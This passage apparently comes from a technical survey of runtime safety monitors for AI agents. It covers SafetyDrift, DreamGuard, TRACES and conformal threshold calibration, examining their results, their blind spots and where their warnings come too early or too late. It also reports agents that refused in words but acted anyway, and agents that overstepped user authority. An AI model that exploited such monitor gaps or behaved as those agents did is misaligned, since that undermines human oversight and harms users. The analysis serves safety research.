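Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, applied Markov chains to office and computer tasks. They wanted to predict leaks that build up over several ordinary-looking steps. Their state has three parts:

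- **Data exposure:** the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, on a five-level scale from none to credentials.
- **Tool escalation:** the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far, from read-only access through writing files and running code to using the network.
- **Reversibility:** whether its actions are fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible.

The first two parts can only rise during a run, so the state keeps some history. For example, an agent that read a password ten steps ago still has the highest data exposure. The three parts combine into 60 detailed states, and 12 rules map these to five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. Reading credentials makes the state at least elevated. The state becomes violated if the agent has also used the network and its actions are irreversible.

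Claude Sonnet attempted 40 tasks in a simulated environment, usually nine or ten times each, which produced 357 runs and 2,947 steps. Rules labelled about 85% of the steps and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, labelled the rest. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the transition probabilities from 285 runs and tested the monitor on the other 72.

Their chain has no "finished" state, so it gives every run a 100% chance of eventually violating safety. Each level can lead to a worse one, and a run can end only in "violated". The stove example would do the same without its "finished" state, since the robot would keep cooking until there was a fire. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish and stop, so their monitor instead calculates the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps.

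Over five steps, the chance was 46.3% from "mild" but only 29.5% from "critical". The reason for this odd result is that the chain combined very different kinds of task. Separate chains gave a more sensible picture:

| Task category | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
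| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Below 5% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Below 5% |

The monitor uses the chain for the current task's category. It works out which state a proposed action would lead to, looks up the risk of later harm from that state and intervenes if the risk exceeds a threshold. The lookup takes less than a microsecond.

### How much SafetyDrift's monitor adds

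On the 72 test runs, 38 of which contained a violation, the monitor caught 94.7% of the violating runs and flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. Its warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. Claude Haiku, judging each action separately, caught 52.6% of the violating runs and flagged 38.2% of the safe ones. With the three most recent actions in its prompt, it caught 57.9% of the violating runs and flagged 47.1% of the safe ones. A simple filter that looked for risky tools caught 44.7% and flagged 55.9%.

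But the task category alone gives almost the same result as the monitor. Flagging every communication and data-handling task, without examining any of the agent's actions, would catch 180 of the 186 violating runs (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe ones (11.7%). The monitor's best results came at thresholds of about 0.4 to 0.5. In the published figures, every data-handling state scores above that range, and every state in the two technical categories scores far below it. The monitor can still indicate when a communication run is becoming risky, but the headline figures are weak evidence that tracking the agent's actions improves detection.

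The test is also easier than it looks because Dhodapkar and Pishori divided the data by run. Each task has several runs, so the test runs probably repeat many of the tasks the monitor learned from. An organisation would want to know how the monitor performs on tasks it has no recordings of.

The labels can also be wrong, because the rules check whether an agent sent an email after accessing sensitive data but not what the email said. An agent that removed every private detail before sending it could still get a "violated" label. Dhodapkar and Pishori accept that this may have inflated the violation rate for communication tasks, which was 100%. It may also have made the language-model judge look worse, because correctly approving a harmless email would have counted as missing a violation.

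Lin and colleagues labeled each hazardous step in SafetyDrift's runs and used those runs to train DreamGuard, which the next section covers.

### What hand-made states leave out

ProbGuard and SafetyDrift can only calculate the risk of harms that somebody has built into their states. SafetyDrift's states were designed for leaks and don't work well for lost records, because only an agent that has accessed sensitive data and used the network can reach "violated". The disk-space agent could therefore delete the only copy of the logs and get no higher than "critical", and usually lower. But if it had already read a sensitive file and downloaded an update, the same deletion would count as a violation, even though nothing had leaked.

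More states could fix this, but each added predicate can double the number of states and leave fewer recorded transitions for each. Dhodapkar and Pishori found that about 200 runs were enough for stable estimates with their five levels, but that their 60 detailed states would benefit from more data.

The software that identifies the state can also be wrong. A detector that searches text for personal data will miss some of it, and if the agent copies the same text into several files, the detector may make the same mistake each time. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper limit on the chance of a policy violation that holds however the errors are related. This is more cautious than multiplying the error rates as if the errors were independent, but it still requires a realistic error rate for each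 detector.

### Dependence on earlier steps

Even accurate states may omit history that affects what happens next. An unattended pan becomes more dangerous as it heats up, but the stove chain assigns the same risk to every unattended step. The developer could split the state into "just left" and "left for a while", but would then need more recordings.

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested how much earlier levels help predict the next one. The current level alone predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and adding the one before that raised it to 83.6%. A statistical test also rejected the assumption that only the current level matters. But a monitor that also used the previous level had exactly the same recall and false positive rate as one that used only the current level, so they kept the simpler version. This comparison is not strong support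 for that choice, because the task category can explain much of the result.

Earlier text can matter as well as earlier actions. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) reports that several models refused a malicious request in words, then inspected files or made changes anyway. The paper uses "safety drift" for this gap between words and actions, not for the build-up of risk that Dhodapkar and Pishori study. Small changes in context over several turns could also add up to a very different action. A chain whose states record only data access and tools would not distinguish an agent that had just refused from one that had agreed.

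ProbGuard's driving results are similarly puzzling because slower cars had a higher calculated risk of collision. When there was no pedestrian or vehicle with the right of way ahead, the calculated chance of an eventual collision was 47.15% for a car moving slower than 0.5 kilometres per hour and 41.58% for a faster one. Wang and Sun suggest that hidden objects may explain the high risk at low speed, and that driving confidently on a clear road may reduce the risk slightly. The slow cars may also have stopped in more dangerous places, which the state doesn't record. The figures describe what tended to follow each state in the recordings, so they don't show that speeding up would make a particular car safer.

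### When the agent or the task changes

The transition probabilities describe a particular agent doing a particular kind of task. Suppose a new version of the cooking robot leaves the stove more often. An attended step now leads to an unattended one with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2, and to "finished" with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5. The chance that a run in the "attended" state eventually ends in a fire rises from 5.4% to 16%. A check that still used the old chain would allow that state, although it no longer meets the 90% rule.

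There is little evidence on how well a chain transfers between models. Dhodapkar and Pishori compared 19 Claude Haiku runs with 182 Claude Sonnet runs of the same tasks. The chance of moving directly from "mild" to "violated" was 11.6% for Haiku and 11.9% for Sonnet. They suggest that the task and the available tools may matter more than the model, but consider 19 runs too few to settle the question. Both models come from the same company, so models from other companies could behave differently.

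ProbGuard learns a separate chain for each task or driving scenario and doesn't update it during use, so a new task needs new recordings. SafetyDrift uses one chain for each category of task, which requires less data but makes it important to identify the category correctly. If the monitor misclassified a communication task as system administration, it would use a chain in which violations are rare and would probably miss the danger.

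The guardrail can also change the behaviour it learned from. If ProbGuard warns the agent and the agent reconsiders, the rest of the run may no longer resemble recordings made without warnings. A developer could record new runs with the guardrail on, but if it works well, those runs will contain few examples of harm. They would show how often the agent causes harm despite the warnings, so the developer would still need unguarded runs in a simulator to estimate how often it would do so without them.

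## Keeping a running risk score during a task

ProbGuard and SafetyDrift can track only what a developer has built into their states. A guardrail can instead learn from recorded runs what information to keep. It keeps a summary of the run so far, and at every step it updates the summary and calculates a new risk score from it. Lin and colleagues built DreamGuard on this idea. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that keeps a running score without predicting the next state.

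### How harmless steps add up

In DreamGuard's example of a leak through a shared folder, the public link is dangerous only because the agent earlier moved an internal file into the folder. The command that creates the link doesn't mention the file, so a guardrail that reads only this command can't distinguish it from one that shares a folder of press photos. To detect the leak, the guardrail needs a record that the agent moved a file there and that the file was internal.

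The disk-space agent could cause harm in the same way. Deleting either the original logs or their backup is safe while the other copy exists. If the agent deletes one and then deletes the other twenty steps later, no record is left.

*State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents* proposes that an agent's actions can lead to risky states in which the agent is more likely to take further risky actions. It reports this effect in an experiment inspired by traffic monitoring.

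*SciTrace* (2026) describes a safety system for agents that do scientific work. The system carries a cumulative risk state from one stage to the next and judges whole sequences of tool calls. It detected 78.8% of the harmful combinations that single-step monitors had missed, but this figure doesn't measure how many safe sequences the system would flag.

### DreamGuard's memory and its two scores

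A language model could reread the whole run before every action, but this takes longer as the run grows. DreamGuard's memory stays the same size. It handles each proposed action as follows:

1. A language model, Qwen3-4B, converts the task instruction, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.
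2. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, combines the observation with its memory of the run.
3. The network adds the proposed action and predicts the next state. This prediction is another list of numbers, so a person can't read it as they could read SafePred's forecasts.
4. Two small networks score the prediction. The immediate-hazard score estimates how likely this action is to cause harm directly. The accumulating-risk score, which the paper calls "prefix risk", estimates how likely the run is to be approaching harm. Neither measures severity.
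5. DreamGuard blocks the action if the immediate-hazard score reaches one threshold. Otherwise it combines the evidence from both scores and holds the action if the result reaches a second threshold.

Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns to predict the embedding of the next observation. It also learns to make its predicted state match the state it infers once the real observation arrives.

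The second stage uses labels that mark hazardous steps. The target for the accumulating-risk score is 1 at the hazardous step and the step before it. With the published settings, it is about 0.51 two steps before the hazard, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 at earlier steps. This stage also adjusts parts of the world model so that its predictions retain evidence of risk. JANUS's reward for useful forecasts has the same purpose.

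The accumulating-risk score can be weak or erratic, so DreamGuard smooths it with two averages. The first is an exponential moving average, *m*, in which older scores gradually lose weight:

*m* (new) = β × *m* (old) + (1 − β) × latest accumulating-risk score

The second, *r*, is the plain average of the last few scores, so it responds more clearly to a brief rise. A noisy-or rule then combines both averages with the immediate-hazard score *h*:

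combined score = 1 − (1 − *w*₁*h*) × (1 − *w*₂*m*) × (1 − *w*₃*r*)

The weights *w* control how much each input counts. The combined score is high if any heavily weighted input is high, and several moderate inputs can also produce a high score. The combined score is better understood as a number to compare with a threshold than as a probability. It would be the chance that at least one of the events occurs if the inputs were independent probabilities and the weights were 1, but the inputs aren't independent because both averages come from the same scores.

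### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose β is 0.5, *m* starts at 0 and *r* covers up to three scores. The weights are 1 for the immediate hazard and 0.5 for each average. DreamGuard blocks an action if its immediate-hazard score is at least 0.8 and holds it if the combined score is at least 0.5.

| Proposed action | Immediate hazard (*h*) | Accumulating risk | Moving average (*m*) | Recent average (*r*) | Combined score | Decision |
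|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the internal file | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 | Run |
| Move it to the workspace folder | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Run |
| Edit an unrelated document | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | Run |
| Create a public link to the folder | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.71 | Hold |

The combined score for the last action is 1 − 0.60 × 0.69 × 0.70 = 0.71. The immediate-hazard score alone would not have stopped the link. If the accumulating-risk score had been 0.10 at all four steps, the combined score would have been 0.46 and the action would have run.

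Neither average can exceed the highest accumulating-risk score it includes, so the averages don't add up risk over time, despite the name. Earlier steps also lose influence quickly. Ten steps after the agent moved the file, that step would have almost no effect on either average. The recurrent network therefore has to retain information about the file, and it has to learn to do so from the training data.

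### The SafetyDrift results

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on runs from SafetyDrift, then tested it on other runs from the same dataset. DreamGuard caught 96.3% of the unsafe runs (its recall) and flagged 3.7% of the safe ones. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged runs that are unsafe, was 96.4%. It intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of the unsafe runs, and its warnings came an average of 3.63 steps ahead.

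The test was probably small. The paper doesn't give its size, but the 96.3% recall and 3.7% false positive rate match 26 out of 27 and 1 out of 27. The recall and false positive rates of all the other guardrails on SafetyDrift also fit 27 runs per class. With one false alarm in 27 safe runs, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

Some of the other figures don't fit a test with 27 unsafe runs. For five of the six competing guardrails, the reported share of early interventions is possible with 31 unsafe runs but not with 27. The appendix mentions a check for duplicated content before the final split, so these figures may come from an earlier version of the test set. Lin and colleagues also repeated the evaluation three times and report recall varying by ±0.2 percentage points. That is impossible with 27 unsafe runs, because a single changed result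 would move recall by 3.7 points.

A bigger concern is that DreamGuard could have learned to flag runs by type of task, since it receives the task instruction. That shortcut works about as well on this dataset as SafetyDrift's own monitor. DreamGuard's false positive rate is lower than the 11.7% the shortcut would give, but with 27 safe runs the difference amounts to about two false alarms.

The timing of the warnings is also consistent with a shortcut. On average, they came more than three steps before the hazard, although the training target at those steps was 0. DreamGuard may have generalised from later steps, or it may have used the shortcut and simply detected a type of task that usually ends badly.

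The paper illustrates accumulating risk with an agent that is updating a Python package with a known vulnerability. The combined score rises to 0.34 when the agent opens the vulnerability report, then falls to 0.007. It jumps to 0.92 when the agent proposes a web request to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and DreamGuard holds the request. Because the score was near zero one step earlier, the example shows neither a gradual build-up of risk nor an early warning.

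The request also poses no obvious harm. The agent's previous command used Python's package installer to list the available versions of the same package, which normally contacts PyPI too, and it scored only 0.007. SafetyDrift's labels depend largely on which tools an agent uses, so DreamGuard may have learned to react to the web-request tool rather than to the effect of using it.

### Results on other benchmarks

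Lin and colleagues then tested DreamGuard on three benchmarks that mostly contain immediate hazards, without retraining it or changing its thresholds. Agent Security Bench (ASB) contains direct and indirect attacks on agents. ASSE-Security covers leaks, misuse of passwords, unauthorised access and planted instructions. The table compares DreamGuard with the competing guardrail with the highest F1 score on each benchmark. AgentDoG-1.5 is a language model trained to judge agent trajectories, and PolicyGuard checks compliance with written policies.

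| Benchmark | DreamGuard recall | DreamGuard false positive rate | Best competitor | Its recall | Its false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | TRACES | 96.3% | 33.3% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | AgentDoG-1.5 | 76.6% | 19.6% |
| ASB | 74.2% | 13.6% | PolicyGuard | 54.4% | 1.9% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | PolicyGuard | 85.1% | 32.5% |

(The false positive rates are shares of safe trajectories.)

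DreamGuard still caught about three-quarters of the unsafe runs on the new benchmarks, so what it learned applies beyond SafetyDrift's task types. But its false positive rate was eight times as high on AgentDojo as on SafetyDrift. Llama Guard 4, a general text filter, had a higher F1 score on AgentDojo (78.3% compared with 74.9%) and flagged only 6.3% of safe runs. DreamGuard also gave early warnings much less often, intervening before the first hazardous step in 34.8% of unsafe runs on ASSE-Security.

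### What each part contributes

Lin and colleagues removed parts of DreamGuard one at a time and tested the results on ASSE-Security.

| Version | Recall | False positive rate | Unsafe runs stopped before the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete DreamGuard | 77.2% | 9.8% | 34.8% |
| No memory of the run | 100.0% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Current state scored instead of predicted state | 76.1% | 25.4% | 43.2% |
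| No immediate-hazard score | 37.5% | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| No accumulating-risk score | 83.4% | 24.9% | 25.8% |
| No averages over time | 70.1% | 10.9% | 34.2% |
| No training in predicting observations | 100.0% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| No second training stage | 64.1% | 2.4% | 9.8% |

Predicting the next state barely changed recall, but it cut the false positive rate from 25.4% to 9.8%. The accumulating-risk score had a similar effect and also produced more early interventions. These comparisons are imperfect because each version has its own threshold, and a version with more false alarms might have looked better at a higher one.

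The immediate-hazard score mattered most, as expected on a benchmark where most hazards are immediate. Lin and colleagues don't report the same comparisons on SafetyDrift, so there is no direct evidence in the study that the accumulating-risk score helps with the slow build-up it was designed to detect.

### DreamGuard with a working agent

In the tests described so far, DreamGuard judged recorded runs, so its decisions couldn't affect what the agent did next. Lin and colleagues also connected it to an agent running on GPT-5.1. The agent attempted 100 tasks from ASSE-Security, 48 unsafe and 52 harmless, with simulated tools and at most six steps per task. A language model judged the outcomes.

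| Guardrail | Safety rate on unsafe tasks | Utility rate on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.75% (9 of 48) | 94.23% (49 of 52) |
| TRACES | 56.25% (27 of 48) | 90.38% (47 of 52) |
| TS-Guard | 66.67% (32 of 48) | 90.38% (47 of 52) |
| DreamGuard | 72.92% (35 of 48) | 90.38% (47 of 52) |

This is a large improvement over having no guardrail, although two harmless tasks were lost. DreamGuard's lead over TS-Guard, which checks individual tool calls, is only three tasks out of 48. Lin and colleagues report that the lead is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that DreamGuard is better.

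The threshold for this test was chosen to allow a false alarm rate of up to 60% on safe runs, so the result doesn't show how DreamGuard would perform with a stricter limit. The six-step limit also leaves little room for harm to build up. For example, an agent might delete a backup early in a long task and the original logs much later, but this test would end before the second deletion.

### How TRACES tracks a run

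DreamGuard needs training data with a label for each hazardous step, while TRACES learns from runs labeled only as safe or unsafe as a whole. At each step, TRACES estimates the probability that the complete run will be unsafe.

In TRACES, a separate language model called the observer reads the run. At each of the agent's actions, TRACES extracts the observer's hidden state, which is the list of numbers inside the model that represents the text it has processed. TRACES then compares each hidden state with eight patterns learned from earlier runs. Each pattern consists of a typical example and a set of directions in which real cases tend to vary from it.

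A recurrent network then receives the hidden state, its similarity to the eight patterns and the change since the previous step. It uses these to update its memory and calculate the probability. TRACES raises a warning when the probability exceeds a threshold.

An unsafe run may begin with ordinary steps, so labelling every step unsafe would train the network to raise alarms too early. Li and colleagues therefore train every step of a safe run towards low risk, but give the early steps of an unsafe run little or no weight. As an invented example, if the weighting began 40% of the way through a ten-step run and rose in a straight line, step four would have a weight of 0, step seven 0.5 and step ten 1. Another training term penalises the network if a later step in an unsafe run doesn't score sufficiently higher than an earlier one.

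When Li and colleagues gave every step the label of its whole run, TRACES warned before the final step in 86.9% of unsafe runs, compared with 41.4% for the normal version. But only 56.6% of those early warnings were correct, compared with 75.9% of the normal version's.

Li and colleagues also examined the steps that matched each pattern most strongly. For the pattern most closely linked to danger, 96.7% of these steps came from unsafe runs. In a typical case, a tool returned an irrelevant web page and the agent carried on as if it had found what it needed. Several other patterns were variations on this. This behavior is a plausible warning sign, but the runs are synthetic, so irrelevant pages may be more common in them than in real work.

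### TRACES's results and where it transfers badly

The main test used ATBench, a set of 1,000 synthetic runs, about half of them unsafe. To measure early detection, Li and colleagues cut each run off at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length. They calculated how often a random unsafe run scored higher than a random safe one, a measure that doesn't require choosing a threshold. Guessing would give 50%. TRACES averaged 82.2% with Qwen3-4B as the observer, and the best competing system, a version of AgentDoG, averaged 62.9%.

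With a threshold applied, TRACES lost its advantage in early detection. It warned before the final step in 47.5% of unsafe runs, compared with 54.5% for that version of AgentDoG. Given complete runs, TRACES caught 93.9% of the unsafe ones, but it flagged about half of those only at the last step. Its published accuracy implies that it also flagged about 28% of safe runs.

Memory of the run helped much more on ASSE-Safety, a set of tasks with more general safety risks, than on ATBench. With Llama-3.1-8B as the observer, a version that scored steps independently ranked runs almost as well on ATBench, at 76.1% compared with 77.9% with memory. On ASSE-Safety, the figures were 64.9% without memory and 80.3% with it.

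Li and colleagues then trained TRACES on ATBench and tested it on two other datasets without retraining.

| Test data | Training data | Accuracy | Warned before the final step | Early ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSE-Safety | ASSE-Safety | 81.6% | 34.5% | 76.9% |
| ASSE-Safety | ATBench | 69.3% | 54.2% | 62.7% |
| ASSE-Security | ASSE-Security | 95.0% | 56.3% | 96.9% |
| ASSE-Security | ATBench | 77.1% | 78.8% | 69.7% |

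The paper describes the rise in early warnings as an improvement, but accuracy and early ranking both fell, which suggests that TRACES was simply raising more alarms. On ASSE-Safety, the published figures imply that its false positive rate rose from about 43% to about 80%.

Lin and colleagues' tests also suggest that TRACES transfers badly. When trained on SafetyDrift and tested on ASB, it flagged 16.2% of the unsafe runs and 21.8% of the safe ones, so the runs it flagged were more likely to be safe than the runs it didn't.

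*PROACT-Agent* (2026) reports better results on unfamiliar data. Its guard had an F1 score of 91.46% on whole data sources left out of training, and it identified the exact step where a run became unsafe in 90.63% of cases. Its training data was much larger, with 155,780 labelled states. But several models together labelled the states, so the unfamiliar sources may still share a labelling style with the training data. *PROACT-Agent* also criticises earlier benchmarks for labelling steps inconsistently within a run, which would affect any running score trained on those labels.

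### Warnings that come too early, too late or never

A running score is useful only if it rises at the right time. The TRACES score did in a run where an agent was collecting information about potential customers. It rose sharply at the sixth step, when the agent copied personal details into a customer database. Four steps later, the agent created a checkout for a $129.99 product without asking the user.

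Li and colleagues also describe two false alarms and two failures to warn in time:

- An agent checked an invoice and confirmed that the payee was genuine before sending a payment reminder. The score jumped after the check that made the reminder safe.
- A user asked an agent to test a customer database with made-up data. The score was high from the first step, probably because the task involved an access key and changes to a customer database.
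- An agent read an equipment identifier from a video thumbnail and used it, without checking it, to change the settings of a heating and cooling system. The score rose only at the final change, although the unverified identifier was already a warning sign.
- An executive told an agent to ignore credit limits while it ran repeated audits, generated 10,000 fake profiles and rendered a detailed visualisation. The score stayed low throughout, because no single step looked dangerous and the harm was the total cost.

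*TRACE* (2026), which describes a different system with a similar name, reports a related failure. Its system underestimated the risk of changing a machine's settings without a speed limit or an operator's approval, because the run contained no obvious signs of an attack.

General-purpose language models more often stop a run too early. In *PASTABench*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of them as monitors on 1,139 synthetic runs. Each run has a marked step where the first sign of risk appears and a later one where continuing would cause irreversible harm. In one run, the first sign is a message that some files carry a "critical asset" tag, and the later step is a command that deletes them in bulk and bypasses confirmation.

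To count as well timed, an interruption had to fall between these two points and name the right type of risk. The best model, GPT-4o, did this in 40.74% of runs. On average, the models interrupted before the first sign of risk in 46.61% of runs and too late in only 0.44%. Smaller models often reacted to alarming words, and they lost most of their ability to warn in advance when Sun and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones.

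Some kinds of accumulated harm don't require a learned score. A program can add up an agent's spending and stop the agent at a fixed limit, which would have caught the executive's expensive audits. A program could also count the remaining copies of each log and block the disk-space agent from deleting the last one, however many steps had passed since it deleted the backup.

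## Setting the threshold and choosing the response

Someone has to decide how high a risk score must be before a guardrail intervenes, and what it should do then. Both choices depend on how much harm an interruption would prevent and what problems it would cause.

### Comparing the cost of stopping with the expected loss

Suppose an action has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, and that intervening costs *c* and always prevents the loss. If the action runs, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Intervening costs *c* whether or not the action would have done any harm. It is therefore cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, which gives the rule:

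intervene when *p* > *c* / *L*

If a review takes $5 of an administrator's time and an action could cause a $2,000 loss, the guardrail should send the action for review whenever the probability of harm exceeds 0.25%.

The threshold of 0.2 in the first disk-space example was far higher, and would make sense only if stopping the deletion were a fifth as bad as losing the logs. The rule also requires a score that represents only probability, because *L* already accounts for severity. SafePred's score represents severity, and AURA's gamma score doesn't separate probability from severity, so neither can be used directly in the formula.

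Interventions sometimes fail. If an intervention prevents the loss with probability *e*, the threshold rises to *c* / (*e* × *L*). For example, if a reviewer stops only half of the harmful actions, the threshold rises from 0.25% to 0.5%, because each $5 review prevents half as much harm on average.

The scores may also overstate or understate the true probability of harm. Suppose a scorer gives each of 1,000 actions a 1% chance of harm, but only one is harmful. Reviewing them all costs $5,000 and prevents one loss of $2,000. A developer can correct the scores by comparing them with outcomes, but this takes a lot of data when harm is rare. For example, 4,000 actions with a true risk of 0.25% would include only about ten harmful ones.

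The rule is impractical for catastrophic losses. If an action could lose $50 million and a review costs $5, the threshold is a one-in-ten-million chance of that loss, and no scorer described so far has been shown to distinguish that risk from one in a million. The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $50 million like a certain loss of $500,000, although only the larger loss might bankrupt the company. A fixed requirement is more practical here, such as Waghmare and Sufi's rule that irreversible actions always need explicit authorisation.

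### Why most alarms are false

On recorded web tasks, SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe actions. Suppose a guardrail with that false positive rate and a recall of 90% checks 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. It catches nine of the ten but also flags about 450 of the 9,990 safe actions, so only about 2% of its alarms are real.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) makes the same point about language models that screen email. When harmful messages are rare, the analysts' workload depends on the false positive rate and hardly on recall. In its example, a false positive rate of 1% sends 500 legitimate emails to analysts every day.

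A guardrail can still be worthwhile when 98% of its alarms are false. Reviewing the 459 alarms at $5 each costs about $2,300, and preventing nine losses of $2,000 each saves $18,000. But this saving depends on reviewers recognising the nine harmful actions among 450 harmless ones.

Long tasks are more likely to be interrupted by mistake because each action can trigger a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance that a safe run of 30 actions has no false alarm is 0.955³⁰, or about 25%, so the guardrail would interrupt about 75% of safe runs at least once. To interrupt only 5% of them, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.17% per action.

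A guardrail's errors are usually correlated. If it misclassifies one step of an unusual task, it will probably misclassify other steps too, so the false alarms may cluster in fewer runs. A developer therefore can't reliably calculate the false-alarm rate per run from the rate per action and should measure it directly.

### Calibrating on whole runs

DreamGuard's thresholds come from a method called split-conformal calibration, which sets a limit on false alarms per run. The developer needs a set of safe runs that played no part in training. Lin and colleagues calibrate the threshold for holding an action as follows:

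1. Calculate DreamGuard's combined score at every step of each safe run.
2. Keep only the highest score from each run, since a single score above the threshold is enough to interrupt it.
3. Sort these maximum scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose an acceptable false positive rate α. With *n* runs, multiply *n* + 1 by 1 − α, round up, and use the score at that position as the threshold.

With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th value, because 100 × 0.95 = 95. A new safe run of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five, above the threshold.

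DreamGuard sets its blocking threshold by applying the same procedure to the immediate-hazard scores, with a stricter limit on false alarms. Either threshold can interrupt a run, so the two limits add up in the worst case. With limits of 5% and 1%, DreamGuard could interrupt up to 6% of safe runs.

The method needs at least 19 runs for a 5% guarantee and 99 for a 1% guarantee. The highest threshold the data can provide is the highest score among the runs. With nine runs, a tenth run has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding that score, which is too high for a 5% guarantee. With 19, the chance falls to one in 20. When there are too few runs, DreamGuard's formula still uses the highest score, but the guarantee no longer holds.

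The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With 99 runs and a 5% target, the actual false positive rate of any one threshold would usually be between about 2% and 9%. More runs narrow this range.

*ConformalGuard* compares conformal calibration with ordinary ways of choosing a threshold. On new data of the same kind as the calibration data, conformal calibration stayed within a 1% target, while the ordinary methods missed it by about 1.2 percentage points on average. With Claude as the classifier, one ordinary method exceeded the target by three points.

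### What the calibration guarantee leaves out

The ranking argument requires future safe runs to resemble the calibration runs closely enough to be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the old and new runs carries no information. A new version of the agent or a new kind of task can break this condition. This probably helps explain why DreamGuard flagged a larger share of safe runs on the three benchmarks that weren't used to set its thresholds. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating with data from the system where DreamGuard will operate.

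Longer tasks alone can break the condition, because a run with more steps has more chances to produce a high score. If a developer sets the threshold for a 5% false positive rate on 10-step runs and then uses it on 30-step runs, the rate rises to about 14%, assuming each block of 10 steps is independent of the others.

The guarantee covers false alarms but does not ensure that the guardrail will catch anything. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) proves a similar limit on false alarms for a system that steers a language model's text away from harmful content. The limit holds no matter how inaccurate the scorer is, but a poor scorer weakens the system's protection by forcing it to use a more lenient threshold.

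*PrefixGuard* (2026) shows how severe this effect can be. It describes monitors that warn when an agent is likely to fail its task. Under a 10% limit on false alarms, 25 of the 48 trained monitors never raised an alarm on the test data, including all 12 for the web benchmark WebArena. The monitors sorted runs into a few risk levels, and successful runs often reached the highest one. Raising alarms even at that level alone would therefore have exceeded the limit.

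The monitor did best on a customer-service benchmark, where one version caught 83.7% of failing runs and flagged 8.8% of successful ones. Another version flagged 11.2% of successful runs, slightly over the limit, which can happen by chance in a finite test.

Tied scores are another problem. In an earlier version of the PrefixGuard analysis, a rounding error counted scores tied with those at the limit as alarms, which inflated both the false alarms and the recall. DreamGuard also intervenes when a score equals the threshold, so its guarantee could fail if many safe runs had the same maximum score.

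A developer who also has recordings of bad runs can require a minimum recall. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for robots. It accepts a threshold only if statistical tests on the calibration data support both a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of timely warnings. If several thresholds pass, it picks the one with the highest rate of timely warnings. If none passes, it selects no threshold, and the developer at least learns that the monitor isn't good enough.

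### A bound on the true probability of harm

Conformal calibration controls how often safe runs are interrupted. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the opposite error, in which the guardrail underestimates the probability of harm. Its guardrail considers many theories of how the world works. It assigns each theory a prior probability and updates this to a posterior probability as data arrives.

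The table applies this to the disk-space agent, with invented numbers.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that deleting the logs causes serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| A complete backup exists | 90% | 0.1% |
| A partial backup exists | 8% | 5% |
| No backup exists | 2% | 90% |

Averaging the three theories gives a 2.3% chance of harm. But if there is no backup, the true chance is 90%. The average is low because the theory that there is no backup seems unlikely. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. If that person is in the minority, a vote gives the wrong answer. Listening to the most worried member is safe, but it gives too much influence to members whose theories barely fit the evidence.

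The simplest result applies when the observations are independent and come from one unchanging process. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the chance of harm under that theory, then selects the theory with the highest product. In this example, it selects the theory that no backup exists, which puts the chance of harm at 90%. With enough data, the selected theory's estimate is certain to be at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

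An agent's observations are rarely independent, because each action affects what it observes next. For this case the guardrail keeps a set of credible theories:

1. List the theories from most to least probable.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own probability.
3. Use the highest chance of harm among the theories that remain.

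With α at 5%, the guardrail keeps the partial-backup theory, because 8% is more than 5% of 98%. It discards the no-backup theory, because 2% is less than 5% of the total. The estimate is therefore 5%. With α at 1%, all three theories remain and the estimate is 90%.

If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the guarantee holds at every step of the run with probability at least 1 − δ. If that prior is 10% and the user wants 95% confidence, δ is 5% and α must be below 0.5%, so the guardrail has to keep all three theories and report 90%. A looser bound, which doesn't require building the set, equals the highest product divided by δ times the same prior. Here it gives 360%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%.

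### What the bound assumes and costs

The true theory must be on the list with a prior probability above zero, and choosing α requires knowing roughly how high that prior is. The guardrail must also calculate the posterior probabilities accurately. Current methods are far from meeting either requirement for a model of a company server. The bound allows harm to be defined in ordinary language, with different theories representing different interpretations, but Bengio and colleagues leave open how to build such a system.

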